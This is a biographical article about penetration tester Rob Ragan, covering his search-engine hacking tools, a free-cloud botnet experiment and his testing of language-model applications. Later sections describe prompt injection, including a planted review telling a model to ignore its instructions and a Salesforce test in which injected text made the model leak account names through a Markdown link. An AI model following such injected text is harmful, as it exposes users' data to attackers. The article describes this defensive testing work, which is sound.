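# Rob Ragan: from search-engine hacking tools to the security of language-model applications

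## Early jobs and posts at Bishop Fox

Rob Ragan is an American penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their own computer systems. He joined the security firm Stach & Liu, now Bishop Fox, in 2009 and became a partner there in 2018. He started out writing software that looks for flaws in web applications, then looked for them himself. In 2023, after some fifteen years of testing ordinary web applications, he began testing products built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to a prompt. That move is the main reason to follow his career. Web security treats any text from outside as a possible attack, and products built on language models constantly take in such text.

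### Penetration tests and code scanners

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses before attackers do. The client and tester first agree on what the tester may touch. The tester then attacks the system much as a criminal would and records what worked so that the client can fix the weaknesses. Suppose an online shop shows a customer's invoice at a web address ending in 1041. The tester logs in as that customer, changes the number to 1042 and gets a stranger's invoice. The shop's software reports no error because the address is valid and the page loads, so the tester has to know that one customer should not be able to read another's invoices.

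Software can do part of this searching. Static analysis checks a program's code for flaws, while dynamic analysis tests the program as it runs. For example, a badly written login page might paste whatever a visitor types as a user name straight into a database command. A static analyser traces that value through the code and raises an alert if it reaches the command without passing through a step that makes it harmless. A dynamic analyser works without the code. It enters a single quotation mark in the user-name box of the live page and examines the reply. That mark ends a piece of text in SQL, the language of most databases, so a database error in the reply suggests that the visitor's typing has become part of the command. An attacker could then write the rest of the command and request the whole customer table, an attack called SQL injection.

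The two methods miss different things. A static analyser covers parts of a program that hardly anyone runs and can point to the faulty line, but it needs the source code. It also raises false alarms, because a check elsewhere in the system may make the suspicious line safe. A dynamic analyser tests the site's actual behaviour without the source code, but it finds nothing on pages it cannot reach, such as those behind a form it cannot fill in. Either kind of tool could easily miss the problem with the shop's invoices, because every line of code works and only the owner knows the rule about who may read what.

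### SPI Dynamics and Hewlett-Packard

According to his Bishop Fox company profile, *Rob Ragan*, he earned a Bachelor of Science in Information Sciences and Technology from Pennsylvania State University, concentrating on system development. He became a software engineer at SPI Dynamics, a web-security company in Atlanta. There he worked on the engines, the parts that do the searching, for two products. He worked on the dynamic analysis engine of WebInspect and the static analysis engine of DevInspect.

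He also led quality assurance and testing for DevInspect, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Rob Ragan*. Testing a tool that finds flaws involves running it on programs with known holes to check that it reports them, and on sound programs to check that it reports nothing. The biography places this work before Ragan's time at Hewlett-Packard (HP), which bought SPI Dynamics in 2007, so he was probably at SPI by the middle of that year.

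SPI sold into a growing market, as companies were putting applications on the web that had previously run behind the corporate firewall. *HP ventures into vulnerability assessment*, an iTnews report on the sale to HP, named SQL injection and cross-site scripting as common risks. In cross-site scripting, an attacker inserts a script into a web page and other visitors' browsers run it. SPI had claimed a 99 per cent success rate in breaching its clients' online applications, though a vendor's figure for its own success warrants some skepticism. More relevant to the sale, iTnews reported that over 60 per cent of SPI's customers used its software together with tools from Mercury, a maker of software-testing products that HP had bought the year before.

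Prince (2007), in *HP Shores Up Security with Purchase, Portfolio*, reported that HP announced the purchase on 19 June 2007 and planned to take SPI's 140 staff into its software unit. *HP Buys SPI Dynamics, Settles Cenzic Patent Dispute* (Babcock, 2007) reported that Cenzic, a rival, sued SPI for patent infringement on 27 July and that HP acquired SPI four days later, which puts the acquisition on 31 July. Writing on 1 October, Babcock also described the acquisition as a month old, but the count from the lawsuit is more exact.

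HP built much of its Application Security Center, a family of products for testing web applications, from what it had bought, including WebInspect. Ragan's job there as a software engineer was therefore probably a continuation of his job at SPI, at least at first. He kept developing testing tools and, according to RSA Conference, also did penetration tests of applications. His biographies mention no earlier penetration tests, so he most likely moved from building scanners to attacking applications himself while at HP.

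Experience with both engines was somewhat unusual, because the industry long sold static and dynamic analysis as separate products. HP completed its purchase of Fortify Software in September 2010, more than a year after Ragan had joined Stach & Liu, and presented combining static and dynamic analysis as the purpose of the deal (HP, 2010).

### From Stach & Liu to Bishop Fox

Stach & Liu was a consultancy, so its staff had a limited time to find the flaws in each client's system, whereas engineers at SPI wrote tests that customers ran on systems the engineers never saw. According to RSA Conference, Ragan concentrated on application security assessment, source code review and secure software design at the firm. Source code review is static analysis done by a person, so it was similar to his work on DevInspect. Within a few years he was also giving conference talks on search-engine hacking and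 free cloud accounts, and these talks first drew notice outside the firm.

He also contributed to *Hacking Exposed Web Applications, Third Edition*, a manual of web attacks and defences published by McGraw Hill in October 2010. The book covers attacks on logins and access controls, injection of hostile input, and attacks on the user's browser. Two of its three authors had ties to Ragan's employers, which may well explain how he came to take part. Their biographies, reproduced by the bookseller Green Bean Books, list Vincent Liu as a managing partner at Stach & Liu and Caleb Sima as the founder of SPI Dynamics.

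It is less clear how much he wrote. His professional biographies call him a contributing author. In the acknowledgments, included in O'Reilly's online edition, the authors thank Ragan and three colleagues, Hernan Ochoa, Justin Hays and Carl Livitt, for "valuable contributions" without linking any of them to a chapter. McGraw Hill lists an eleventh chapter, on web application security scanners. Nothing connects Ragan with it, though the subject would have suited a former WebInspect engineer. The chapter may never have been printed, since O'Reilly's table of contents stops at chapter 10.

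Stach & Liu changed its name to Bishop Fox on 3 June 2013. The new name comes from two film characters (Bishop Fox, 2013). Martin Bishop leads a team that breaks into banks in *Sneakers* (1992), and Lucius Fox is the adviser who runs Wayne Enterprises in Christopher Nolan's Batman films. Bishop stood for the firm's "offensive" services, penetration tests and assessments, and Fox for its "defensive" ones, in which it reviews a client's whole security programme and bases its advice on what the attacks found. Ragan has worked mostly on the offensive services.

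### Partner, researcher, strategist

Only some of Ragan's job titles at Bishop Fox can be dated with confidence. An undated RSA Conference biography lists him as Senior Security Associate. It uses the firm's new name, so he held that post in June 2013 or later, unless someone updated the wording afterwards. At some point he was a senior penetration tester and managed the firm's teams in Atlanta and San Francisco, according to Dark Reading's author page, *Rob Ragan*, which describes both jobs as past.

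Bishop Fox (2018) announced on 8 March 2018 that it had made Ragan a partner, along with Andrew Wilson, who oversaw the consulting practice. The promotion gave both men a share in the ownership of the firm, which was then adding consultants and had just opened an office in Europe. Bishop Fox labelled the portraits it issued that day "Managing security consultant", so that was probably Ragan's working title at the time. According to the announcement, he devised security solutions for Fortune 1000 clients and solved technical problems for them. Vincent Liu, by then managing partner, praised his "technical excellence, grit, and commitment". Such praise is routine in promotion announcements, and Ragan's nine years with the firm and his stake in it are better evidence of his standing there.

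Partnership concerns ownership, and Ragan's job title kept changing while he was a partner. Bishop Fox billed him as a Principal Researcher, and Gwen Castro as chief of staff to the chief executive, when the two spoke at IG3 West, an industry event. The company's list of his talks places the event between one in August 2019 and another in 2020. Dark Reading also describes him as a principal researcher, working on ways for the firm to test clients' systems continuously and at scale, whereas a traditional penetration test happens once and ends with a report. As a former scanner engineer, he had obvious reasons to take up that problem. It came to define his later posts, the latest of which put him in charge of the firm's strategy for "continuous security automation".

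Two more of Ragan's titles are undated. He is "Principal Architect & Researcher" in a conference profile, BSidesSF's *Rob Ragan*, and "principal architect and security strategist" in a podcast listing, Chartable's *Rob Ragan on the excitement of AI solving security problems*. The BSidesSF profile is on the site of the 2019 conference but mentions that Ragan has "recently delved into" large language models. His talk at BSides San Francisco, *Twist & Shout: Ferris Bueller's Guide to Abuse Domain Permutations*, was about the abuse of web addresses that differ slightly from real ones, and the earliest item about language models in Bishop Fox's list of his work dates from October 2023. Someone must have revised the profile after the event, so it is not evidence that he was working on AI in 2019.

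By 29 May 2025 he was Principal Technology Strategist, the title given with an interview on CyberScoop's *bishop fox* topic page. His undated Bishop Fox profile gives the same title, and the latest item under his name there is a blog post of 9 February 2026 about how few of their applications most companies test. The profile could be out of date, but the page of at least one former consultant, Bishop Fox's *Ryan Basden*, is marked "Former Fox", and Ragan's is not. Starlog's *Rob Ragan*, a profile on the publishing site he founded, lists articles from May 2026 and describes him as an "offensive security researcher and AI agent architect". It doesn't mention Bishop Fox, but that is weak evidence that he had left. He was most likely still with the firm in February 2026, and it is uncertain whether he was there late in the year.

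## Search-engine hacking tools and the free-cloud botnet, 2010–2014

Ragan's first well-known research, with his colleague Francis Brown, was on search-engine hacking, which means using specialised search queries to find exposed files, login pages or flaws that a search engine has indexed.

A search engine's crawler is a program that follows links from site to site and copies what it finds into an index. If a link leads to a payroll spreadsheet left in a public folder by mistake, and the server does not require a login, the crawler cannot detect the mistake and indexes the file like any other. Hardly anyone then comes across it, because an ordinary search lists thousands of more popular pages first.

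The search operator `site:` limits results to one domain, `filetype:` to one kind of file, and `intitle:` and `inurl:` to pages with a given word in their title or address. Combining two of them can exclude almost everything except the file the searcher wants. The searcher can also learn a lot from the results page without contacting the site owner's server, so the owner's logs don't record the search.

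### Johnny Long's database

The security researcher Johnny Long had made the technique popular years earlier. His Google Hacking Database, a public collection of revealing queries, began in 2004, and a book followed in February 2005, according to the timeline in *Pulp Google Hacking* (Brown and Ragan, 2011). Long also spoke regularly on the subject, and the programme for Black Hat (2005), a large security conference in Las Vegas, advertised the return of his Google talk with new material.

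Brown and Ragan (2010), in *Lord of the Bing*, listed the database's categories as they stood that April:

| Category | Searches |
|---|---|
| Pages containing login portals | 232 |
| Files containing "juicy info" | 230 |
| Advisories and vulnerabilities | 215 |
| Online devices, such as printers and cameras | 201 |
| Files containing passwords | 135 |
| Web server detection | 72 |
| Sensitive directories | 61 |
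| Pages containing network or vulnerability data | 59 |
| Error messages | 58 |
| Vulnerable files | 57 |
| Vulnerable servers | 48 |
| Footholds | 21 |
| Files containing usernames | 15 |
| Sensitive online shopping information | 9 |

The total is 1,413 searches. These figures are numbers of queries, not exposed files, and any one of the 135 password searches might find thousands of files or none.

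An organisation can run the same queries on its own site. Suppose an employee of a museum searches for `site:example.org filetype:xls`, using the museum's domain, and finds a dozen price lists and a spreadsheet of volunteers' home telephone numbers, which someone uploaded years ago to share with a colleague. The museum should first delete the spreadsheet from the server, then ask the search engine to remove its stored copy, and repeat the search a few days later. Removing only the search result would leave the file open to anyone who has the address. The server's logs may show whether strangers have already downloaded the file.

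Brown and Ragan also advised site owners to keep their robots.txt file up to date. This file lists the parts of a site that crawlers should skip. Crawlers can ignore it, and anyone can read it, including people looking for folders the owner wants to hide, so it can't replace a login.

### Lord of the Bing and the alert feeds

By 2010 search companies had made this kind of searching harder to automate. Microsoft switched off `inurl:` and two related operators in its search engine in March 2007. Google shut down an interface that programs used for searching in September 2009, and its bot detection could block programs that used the ordinary search page.

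Brown and Ragan released their first tools on 21 April 2010 during a talk at the InfoSec World conference (Brown and Ragan, 2010, *Google and Beyond*). They presented "Lord of the Bing" at Black Hat on 29 July and the next day at DEF CON, the hacker conference that follows it. GoogleDiggity ran long lists of queries through an application programming interface (API) that Google provided for other people's software, so the bot detection did not block it. However, the API limited the number of results. Foundstone's SiteDigger, an older tool that used the same API, got at most 64 per query.

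BingDiggity did the same with Microsoft's Bing. Earlier Bing tools could map a company's websites but had no queries for finding flaws, so Brown and Ragan translated Long's, partly by replacing operators that Bing lacked, such as `allintitle:`, with ones it had. Some queries translated poorly because Bing's `filetype:` recognised only 12 file extensions.

A third tool, GoogleScrape Diggity, imitated ordinary visitors to Google's mobile site to get around the limit on results. Brown and Ragan labelled it as violating Google's terms of service in the DEF CON version of their slides, *Lord of the Bing* (2010). The free-cloud botnet raised the same issue on a larger scale in 2014.

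The more original part of the project was for defenders. Checking for exposed files by hand is tedious, and a company that does it every three months may leave a file exposed for nearly that long. It may also miss a page that has dropped out of the index but is still on the server. Brown and Ragan therefore set up a Google Alert, a standing search that reports newly indexed pages, for each query in their collection. They published the results as RSS feeds, lists of new items that software can check automatically. At Black Hat they announced feeds for 1,623 Google queries. In the DEF CON slides, the number was more than 2,400, plus over 900 for Bing.

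The feeds covered the whole web, so a subscriber needed a filter. AlertDiggity, a small Windows program, monitored the feeds and notified the user when a new item matched the user's own domain. If the museum had used it and the spreadsheet had matched one of the queries, a warning would have appeared soon after Google indexed the file. The warning would still have come later than ideal, since the file was public before Google found it.

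By August 2011 the feeds were producing about 3,000 new hits a day. Brown and Ragan billed them as the world's largest live repository of vulnerabilities, but that was an overstatement, because a hit was only a page that matched a query. A programming tutorial that quoted a database error would match, and so would a broken online shop. The feeds were also public, so an attacker could subscribe as easily as a defender.

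### Pulp Google Hacking

Brown and Ragan presented "Lord of the Bing" at HackCon in Oslo in February 2011 and returned to Black Hat on 3 August to present "Pulp Google Hacking". The earlier tools mostly just listed search results, while several of the new ones downloaded the files and examined them.

FlashDiggity found Flash files, the small programs that then ran many websites' animations and games. It took them apart and looked for flaws in the code, a form of static analysis that Ragan knew from DevInspect. DLP (data loss prevention) Diggity searched downloaded documents for data such as credit card and US Social Security numbers. It had many documents to search, since by Brown and Ragan's count, Google's results for PDF files had grown from 10.9 million in 2004 to 513 million in 2011.

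Other additions included a tool for Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, and one with more than 130 searches for flaws in public source code, including passwords and Amazon cloud keys that programmers had left in it. MalwareDiggity used Bing to list the sites that a company's pages linked to and checked them against Google's list of dangerous sites. A match could mean that someone had broken into the company's site and planted the link.

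Brown and Ragan gave two pieces of evidence that real attackers searched this way. One was a statement by rivals of the hacking group LulzSec that the group chose its victims through Google, but rivals are not a reliable source. The better evidence is a leaked chat log in which a participant shares a query for the saved settings of virtual private networks (VPNs), which employees use to reach a company's internal systems, and explains how to recover a password from them. Another participant points out that a whole group shares this password, so an intruder would still need an employee's own.

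The participant had taken the query from a leaked email by the head of HBGary Federal, a security firm. The same query appears as an example in Brown and Ragan's 2010 DEF CON slides. Security professionals and intruders were evidently using the same material, so publishing more of it helped both. The argument for publishing is that intruders already had queries like these, while many vulnerable organisations had never checked what the queries could expose.

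The two men gave a third Diggity talk, "Tenacious Diggity", at DEF CON on 29 July 2012. According to the abstract, reproduced in InfoconDB's *Tenacious Diggity* (2012), the new tools included one for finding a company's data on sites it didn't control, such as Dropbox or the text-sharing site Pastebin. This filled a gap, because a search limited to the museum's own domain would never find its spreadsheet on another site.

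In *SearchDiggity Dig Before They Do* (2012), an ISSA Journal article, a reviewer from outside the firm ran SearchDiggity, the combined Windows program, against their own site. The article advised choosing queries to suit the target. For example, there was no point in looking for traces of Adobe ColdFusion on a site that did not use it.

Ragan's share of the work on Diggity is unclear. He and Brown presented the three main talks together, but Bishop Fox's current project page, *Google Hacking Diggity Project*, lists Brown as lead researcher and as the creator of SearchDiggity.

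### Whether the tools still work

Most of Diggity no longer works as designed, because it depended on services that Google and Microsoft have withdrawn. The Google feeds failed first. Google closed Google Reader, its RSS service, on 1 July 2013 and stopped delivering alerts by RSS, as Bishop Fox explained that August in a note on the project's defence-tools page. The Bing and Shodan feeds were still running then. (Shodan is a search engine for devices connected to the internet.)

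BingDiggity lost its source of results when Microsoft retired its public Bing search APIs on 11 August 2025. After Google retired the API that GoogleDiggity first used, Brown and Ragan moved the tool to another one, which Google's *Custom Search JSON API* documentation describes as closed to new customers and due to end on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, GoogleDiggity could work only for existing customers of that API, and only until that date.

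Google is also ending the option for custom search engines to cover the entire web, which made this API useful to testers. In *Google Reconnaissance, Sprinter-style*, VandenBrink advised testers to use that option to find a client's sensitive data on other people's sites. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* announcement limits new engines to chosen sites, with a maximum of 50 domains, and lets existing engines keep the option until the same January deadline.

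Bishop Fox still presents the tools on its main project page, without mentioning the end of the Bing and Google APIs. Part of the page looks as if someone ran it through word-swapping software, with "chase engines" in place of "search engines", so the firm probably has not looked at it closely for some time. Although the software no longer works, OSINT Combine's *Has (Google's obsession with) AI ruined Google Dorking?* (2026) reported in July that searching Google with operators still works "for now", so the museum could still check its own domain by hand.

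### CloudBots

Ragan's next project was with Oscar Salazar, a colleague thanked in the 2011 Diggity slides. They wanted to know whether they could build a botnet, a group of computers that an attacker controls remotely, from free cloud accounts instead of the usual malware-infected machines. They presented their findings at the RSA Conference on 27 February 2014 as "Cloud Ninja: Catch Me If You Can!" and at Black Hat on 6 August as "CloudBots: Harvesting Crypto Coins Like a Botnet Farmer".

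The method came out of a penetration test of a sweepstakes website, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Create Legal Botnet Abusing Free Cloud Service Offers* (2014). Ragan and Salazar had shown the site's owner that an attacker could improve the odds of winning by entering under many email addresses. Meanwhile they kept receiving offers of free servers, storage and places to run code. The companies wanted to attract developers, and many verified new customers only by emailing them a link to open.

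That check proves only that a person or program can read mail sent to the address. One person can pass it many times, because anyone who controls a domain can create as many addresses there as they like, and software can open the links. Ragan and Salazar wrote a program that registered accounts this way, then used an ordinary system administrator's tool to send commands to all of them at once.

The pair ended up with about a thousand accounts. *How Hackers Hid A Money Mining Botnet In Amazons Cloud*, Packet Storm's copy of a July 2014 Wired article, places the accounts at about 15 services, chosen from more than 150 whose sign-up process the pair had tested. Peters (2014), in *CloudBot*, writes that the accounts were spread over roughly 150 services. Wired's version is more likely because it separates the services tested from those used, and Peters probably merged the two.

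The often-quoted 66 per cent is the share of the roughly 150 services tested that required only a confirmed email address, or about 100 services. The rest also required a credit card, a phone number or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software). Ragan and Salazar looked for services with free offers, many of them start-ups keen to sign up users quickly, so the figure does not describe cloud companies in general.

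In one experiment, Ragan and Salazar mined Litecoin, a cryptocurrency that pays people for computing work. Each account earned about 25 cents a day at the exchange rate then, so all thousand would have made about $1,750 a week. They stopped the main operation within hours to limit the cost to the providers, but left a few miners running for two weeks. No provider detected them or shut them down. That is reasonable evidence of poor monitoring, though a few miners are much easier to miss than a thousand.

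They also estimated that the botnet could send as much attack traffic as 20,000 home computers. This figure is less well supported because they never measured it. They said their test targets went offline too quickly.

Real abuse would have cost the providers money. Many of them rented servers from Amazon and offered some as free trials, so Amazon billed them for the computing that fake customers used. Security people now call a similar harm "denial of wallet." Salazar said Amazon had once let people sign up with only an email address, but by 2014 it also required a credit card and a text message.

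### Anti-automation controls

Anti-automation controls, such as CAPTCHAs, text messages and card checks, stop scripts from using a service as if they were many human users. Ragan acknowledged that attackers can get around these controls, and told eWEEK (*How to Prevent Automated Cloud Fraud*) that he had done so at some providers, but their purpose is to make each fake account more expensive.

Cloudmark's *Black Hat 2014* (2014), a blog post by an email-security firm that watched the talk, gives black-market prices of five cents for a webmail account and fifty dollars for a verified PayPal account. The post therefore suggested charging new customers one dollar through PayPal. A Litecoin miner earning 25 cents a day would earn back the dollar in four days. But if the provider allowed only one account for each PayPal account, the miner would need more than 200 days to recover its costs, and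 most free trials would be over by then.

Every extra registration step also drives away real customers, so Ragan and Salazar suggested adding steps only when something looks wrong. If a service that normally gets 100 registrations a day receives 1,000 in ten minutes, it can require a phone number until the rush ends. This keeps registration open, whereas some providers had already suspended their free offers because of abuse. This approach would not catch a patient attacker who registers a few accounts a day, so a provider also has to watch what accounts do after registration.

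The slides for the Black Hat talk, Bishop Fox's *CloudBots* (2014), list several warning signs: a form filled in faster than a person could type, an email domain that is only days old, and a new account that does exactly what hundreds of others have just done. A provider can also limit what new accounts can do, or it can let customers sign in through a larger company such as Facebook and rely on that company's checks.

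### The objection about terms of service

Ragan and Salazar wrote in the abstract of *CloudBots* (2014) that they had built the botnet "semi-legally" and that "we violate the hell out of some terms of service", although Dark Reading's headline described it as legal.

The legal argument in the researchers' favour was that they infected nobody's computer and used only accounts that the providers gave away. At the time, it was in dispute whether breaking a website's terms was a crime in the United States. Such breaches had played a part in some prosecutions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, including that of the activist Aaron Swartz, but at least one court had ruled that a breach of terms alone was not computer fraud. The Supreme Court's narrower reading of the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) has since strengthened the researchers' argument, although it left open how far contract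 terms matter.

The ethical objection is more serious, because the providers had not given the permission that a penetration tester gets from a system's owner. Ragan and Salazar took computing time under invented identities, and modelled some of the email addresses on real ones from past data breaches. They also had limited control of the experiment at first. Salazar told the RSA audience that they had written a way to start the botnet but none to stop it, and had to write one hurriedly in the middle of the night.

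Ragan and Salazar replied that providers needed better controls regardless of the law, and that criminals were already exploiting the weakness. They pointed to AppFog and Engine Yard, two hosting companies that had shut down or turned off free offers after abuse. They declined to name the services they had used, but planned to release the software that created and controlled the accounts, along with tools for defending against it.

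The reply justifies some of the work better than the rest. They needed only one sign-up at each service to learn that two-thirds relied on email. Learning whether anyone would notice a miner required some secrecy, since a provider that knew of the test would have been watching, but a few accounts would have been enough. Using the full thousand accounts mainly showed that the method scaled and made the talk more striking. In *Building a Legal Botnet in the Cloud*, Schneier (2014) saw no reason why the botnet could not grow much larger.

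Ragan predicted that such botnets would become more common, and criminals later built them on a large scale. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a South African group, Automated Libra, that mined cryptocurrency on free cloud trials. At its peak, the group created three to five accounts a minute on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Fake registration has since spread to AI services, whose free or cheap access is also worth reselling. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. This check is much stronger than those used by most of the services in the 2014 test, but it is also far more burdensome for honest customers.

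### Later work on cloud exposure

Ragan and Salazar later returned to the problem Diggity had addressed, how to find what an organisation has unknowingly exposed. By then much of the exposed material was in rented cloud systems, where an address can appear and disappear within hours, often too quickly for a search engine or an outside scanner to find it. They spoke about this in 2020 at Art into Science, a security conference in Austin. Later that year they presented a free tool, SmogCloud, at Black Hat, held online because of the pandemic. Bishop Fox also announced a SmogCloud talk by Ragan for Global AppSec San Francisco 2020.

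SmogCloud reads the settings of a company's Amazon cloud accounts and lists whatever is reachable from the internet, including forgotten systems that nobody monitors. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, it covered about 13 Amazon services and could check hundreds of accounts. Because it needs permission to read those settings, it is far less useful to an outsider than a public list of search queries. It also cannot find anything in an account the security team has not connected to it, such as one an employee opened with a personal credit card.

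## The move to testing applications built on language models, 2023–2024

Ragan came to AI security through his clients. Bishop Fox had already tested some machine-learning systems, including ones that collected images for training self-driving cars. Its testers often looked at how well the application and surrounding infrastructure protected the client's intellectual property as the client gathered and stored the data. From about the start of 2023, more and more clients asked about generative AI and language models.

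That date comes from Ragan and Shih (2024), *Tales from the Forefront*, an interview of 30 July 2024 in which Ragan described growing demand "over the last 18 months". Kathryn Shih interviewed him for the blog of Forgepoint Capital, which invested $25 million in Bishop Fox in February 2019 (Bishop Fox, 2019) and still lists the investment as active on its portfolio page. The interview is therefore friendly, and outsiders can't check Ragan's cases because he named no clients. But the cases are specific, and others have since described the same kinds of flaws.

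In mid-2024, most of the projects Ragan saw were tools for the client's own employees, such as those for searching and summarising internal documents. Far fewer companies offered a language model to their customers, and those that did usually had an early version of a support chatbot. Ragan found little resilience in the first versions, which clients often rushed to release. Companies that sold AI products had done better, partly because they had seen more go wrong. These observations come from one firm's clients, and companies that pay for penetration tests probably take security more seriously than most.

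### Templates and talks

Penetration testers have to write up every flaw for the client, and starting from standard text saves time. On 5 November 2023, Bishop Fox put *LLM Testing Findings Templates*, a free collection of such text for language-model flaws, on GitHub. Ragan maintains it with colleagues. The tester picks the template that matches the flaw, fills in the details and sends the result to whoever has to fix it. The templates also cover usability problems, which penetration tests normally leave out. The collection was small, and nobody changed it between mid-February and mid-November 2024, a long gap in a fast-moving field.

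Ragan gave a talk on the subject, "Crafting Security in the Language of Algorithms and Machines", at an online SecurityWeek summit on 6 December 2023 (Bishop Fox, 2023). He was due to give "Testing LLM Algorithms While AI Tests Us" on 15 February 2024 at a meetup near Boston where talks lasted 10 to 20 minutes, according to Bishop Fox's *Rob Ragan to Speak at Boston Security Meetup* (2024). The two abstracts list the same takeaways in almost the same words, so these were probably versions of one talk. The notes to his *Security Conversations* podcast episode of 7 December 2023 link to a talk with the second title, so that title may be older than the meetup.

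The abstract of Bishop Fox's *Testing LLM Algorithms While AI Tests Us* lists three methods. Threat modelling means working out in advance what an attacker might want from a system and how they might get it. In API testing, the tester sends requests directly to the interface behind the chat window, and in red teaming, the tester acts as a determined attacker. Web security testers already used all three, so the main change was applying them to language-model applications.

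In April 2024 Ragan, by then Principal Technology Strategist, appeared on AI CyberSecurity Podcast's *The Evolution of Pentesting with AI* (2024) and discussed how to threat-model a language model. The notes to the *Security Conversations* episode also mention AI regulation, but they don't attribute those points to Ragan or the host, so his own views can't be inferred from them.

### Prompt injection

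An LLM application is a product built around a language model, including its data sources, tools, accounts and interface. Suppose the online shop with the invoice problem adds a support chatbot. The model, which the shop probably rents from a larger company, only produces text in reply to text. The shop's application adds standing instructions, the help pages, a connection to the order database and the chat window. When a customer asks about returning a sofa, the application finds the relevant help pages and sends them to the model along with the instructions and the question. Supplying a model with documents this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

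In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the application's. The attacker can type this text into the chat or leave it where the application will read it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a product review that tells the model to ignore its instructions and recommend a different product. A customer who asks for a summary of the reviews could then get the attacker's recommendation without seeing the review it came from.

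Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and in both attacks a program mixes its own instructions with text from outside. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the visitor's typing separately, so the typing can't become part of the command. But a language model receives the instructions, the question and the review together as one text. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that there might never be a proper fix for prompt injection, The Record reported. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes systems built on language models as "inherently confusable" and advises owners to manage the risk through careful design, since no product will remove it.

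### Testing the model or the whole application

Some clients wanted Bishop Fox to test only the model's replies and the filters around them. For these tests, testers tried prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safety restrictions. More often, clients asked for a test of the whole application, which Ragan preferred. Most companies took an existing model, rented hosting for it and built their own software around it. A client can change little inside such a model, but it can fix its own software, where Ragan saw many of the basic mistakes.

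One of Ragan's examples was a flaw in the web application, not in the model's behavior. A web application gives each visitor's session an identifier to tell visitors apart. In some chatbots, Ragan's team could change the identifier and read someone else's conversation. A tester who only typed prompts into the chat window could have missed this for weeks. The mistake is much the same as the one with the shop's invoice numbers, but the damage can be worse because people tell chatbots about their health, their money or their employer's plans.

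Bishop Fox's undated data sheet, *AI & LLM Security Testing*, presents attacks on the model and ordinary application testing as a single service. The firm has a commercial reason to recommend this broader test, which takes more of its consultants' time. But the chat-log case is a good argument for combining the two, because testing only the model would have missed the flaw.

The narrower test still makes sense when the main worry is what a chatbot might be prompted to say, but it needs to be repeated. Ragan pointed out that a new version of a model can break something or introduce a security problem even if the client's code stays the same, so he advised clients to keep a set of test cases and rerun them at each change. Even then, a single run in which no attack works is weak evidence that the application is safe. In Bishop Fox's *You're Pen Testing AI Wrong*, one of his colleagues explains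 that an attack may work once and then fail, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When that happens, the firm gives the client the full transcript.

### The Salesforce test

Ragan's most detailed case involved Salesforce, a service companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. The client's employees could ask a language model about accounts and sales opportunities, and a plugin gave the model access to the data. Bishop Fox's testers wrote text that made the system retrieve the name of every account, encode the names to fit into a web address, and add them to the address of a server the testers controlled. The application displayed the result as a link because it accepted Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. When a user followed the link, their browser sent the account names to the testers' server.

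Each part of the system did something fairly ordinary. The plugin had permission to read accounts, models often include links in their replies, and browsers open the links people click. The client could have stopped the attack at several points. For example, the plugin could have returned only the accounts the employee was working on, or the application could have not displayed links to outside sites. Both measures would help even if the model followed every instruction in the payload.

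Ragan did not explain how a real attacker would have got the payload to the model. An employee would gain little by typing it in, because employees could already ask about the accounts. The attack is more worrying if the text can come from outside, such as in a customer's message that someone has copied into Salesforce. The attack required a click, which gave some protection, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a variant that uses an image instead of a link. The browser fetches the image as soon as the chat window displays it, so the data leaves without a click.

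Shih compared the case to an old rule of web programming, that a site must make users' text harmless before displaying it or be open to cross-site scripting. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, covers the language-model version in its category *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. In one scenario there, an attacker gets a model to produce a script, and the application passes it unchecked to a victim's browser.

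Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned*, an account of another firm's audit, shows how such a flaw can combine with ordinary web mistakes. The auditors got a script to run in a chatbot conversation. The cookie that kept users logged in lacked the usual protections, so the script could read it. An attacker who steals such a cookie can often use the victim's account. This supports Ragan's preference for testing the whole application, since a report on the chatbot alone would have understated how serious the flaw was.

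Ragan also mentioned remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on the victim's system. This can happen if a model's tools can download and store files. Other applications kept API keys, which are passwords for software, in the model's standing instructions, where an attacker might get them.

### Denial of wallet

An ordinary web page costs almost nothing to send, but a company that rents a language model usually pays for every reply. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone runs up the victim's usage bill or exhausts its spending cap so that the service stops. Suppose the shop pays two cents per answer and has a monthly cap of $2,000. A script sending ten questions a second would reach the cap in under three hours, and customers would have no chatbot for the rest of the month. Without the cap, the chatbot would keep working, but the shop might not notice the attack until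 the bill arrived.

In the Ragan and Shih interview, Ragan called this one of the most unexpected and common problems his team had seen, and placed it among the top 15 findings the team reported to clients. Most companies had not considered anti-automation controls. The 2014 free-cloud experiment had exploited the same gap.

OWASP's lists include denial of wallet under "unbounded consumption", as Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains. That category rose from tenth place to sixth in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP advises companies to limit how many requests one source can make in a given time. The 2014 experiment shows the weakness of that advice, because an attacker with a thousand accounts can make a thousand times as many requests. The limit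 works only if new accounts are hard to create in bulk. The shop should also limit the length of replies, since a user can ask for a very long one.

Ragan also warned about failures not caused by attackers. In mid-2024, OpenAI's service had been available for less than 99 per cent of the previous 90 days, which works out at more than seven hours of downtime a month. Most companies had no second provider to switch to. Availability may have changed since then, but a company that depends on a single provider still loses service when that provider goes down.

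### Listing what an assistant may do

Ragan thought many companies were wasting effort on deny lists, which set out what an assistant must refuse. Nobody can list every harmful request or every way of phrasing one. He advised clients to write an allow list instead, describing what they expected the assistant to do, based for example on their customer-support questions. This is an old security principle, and he complained that data science teams were ignoring it because they thought they could use more machine learning to "ML their way out of the problem".

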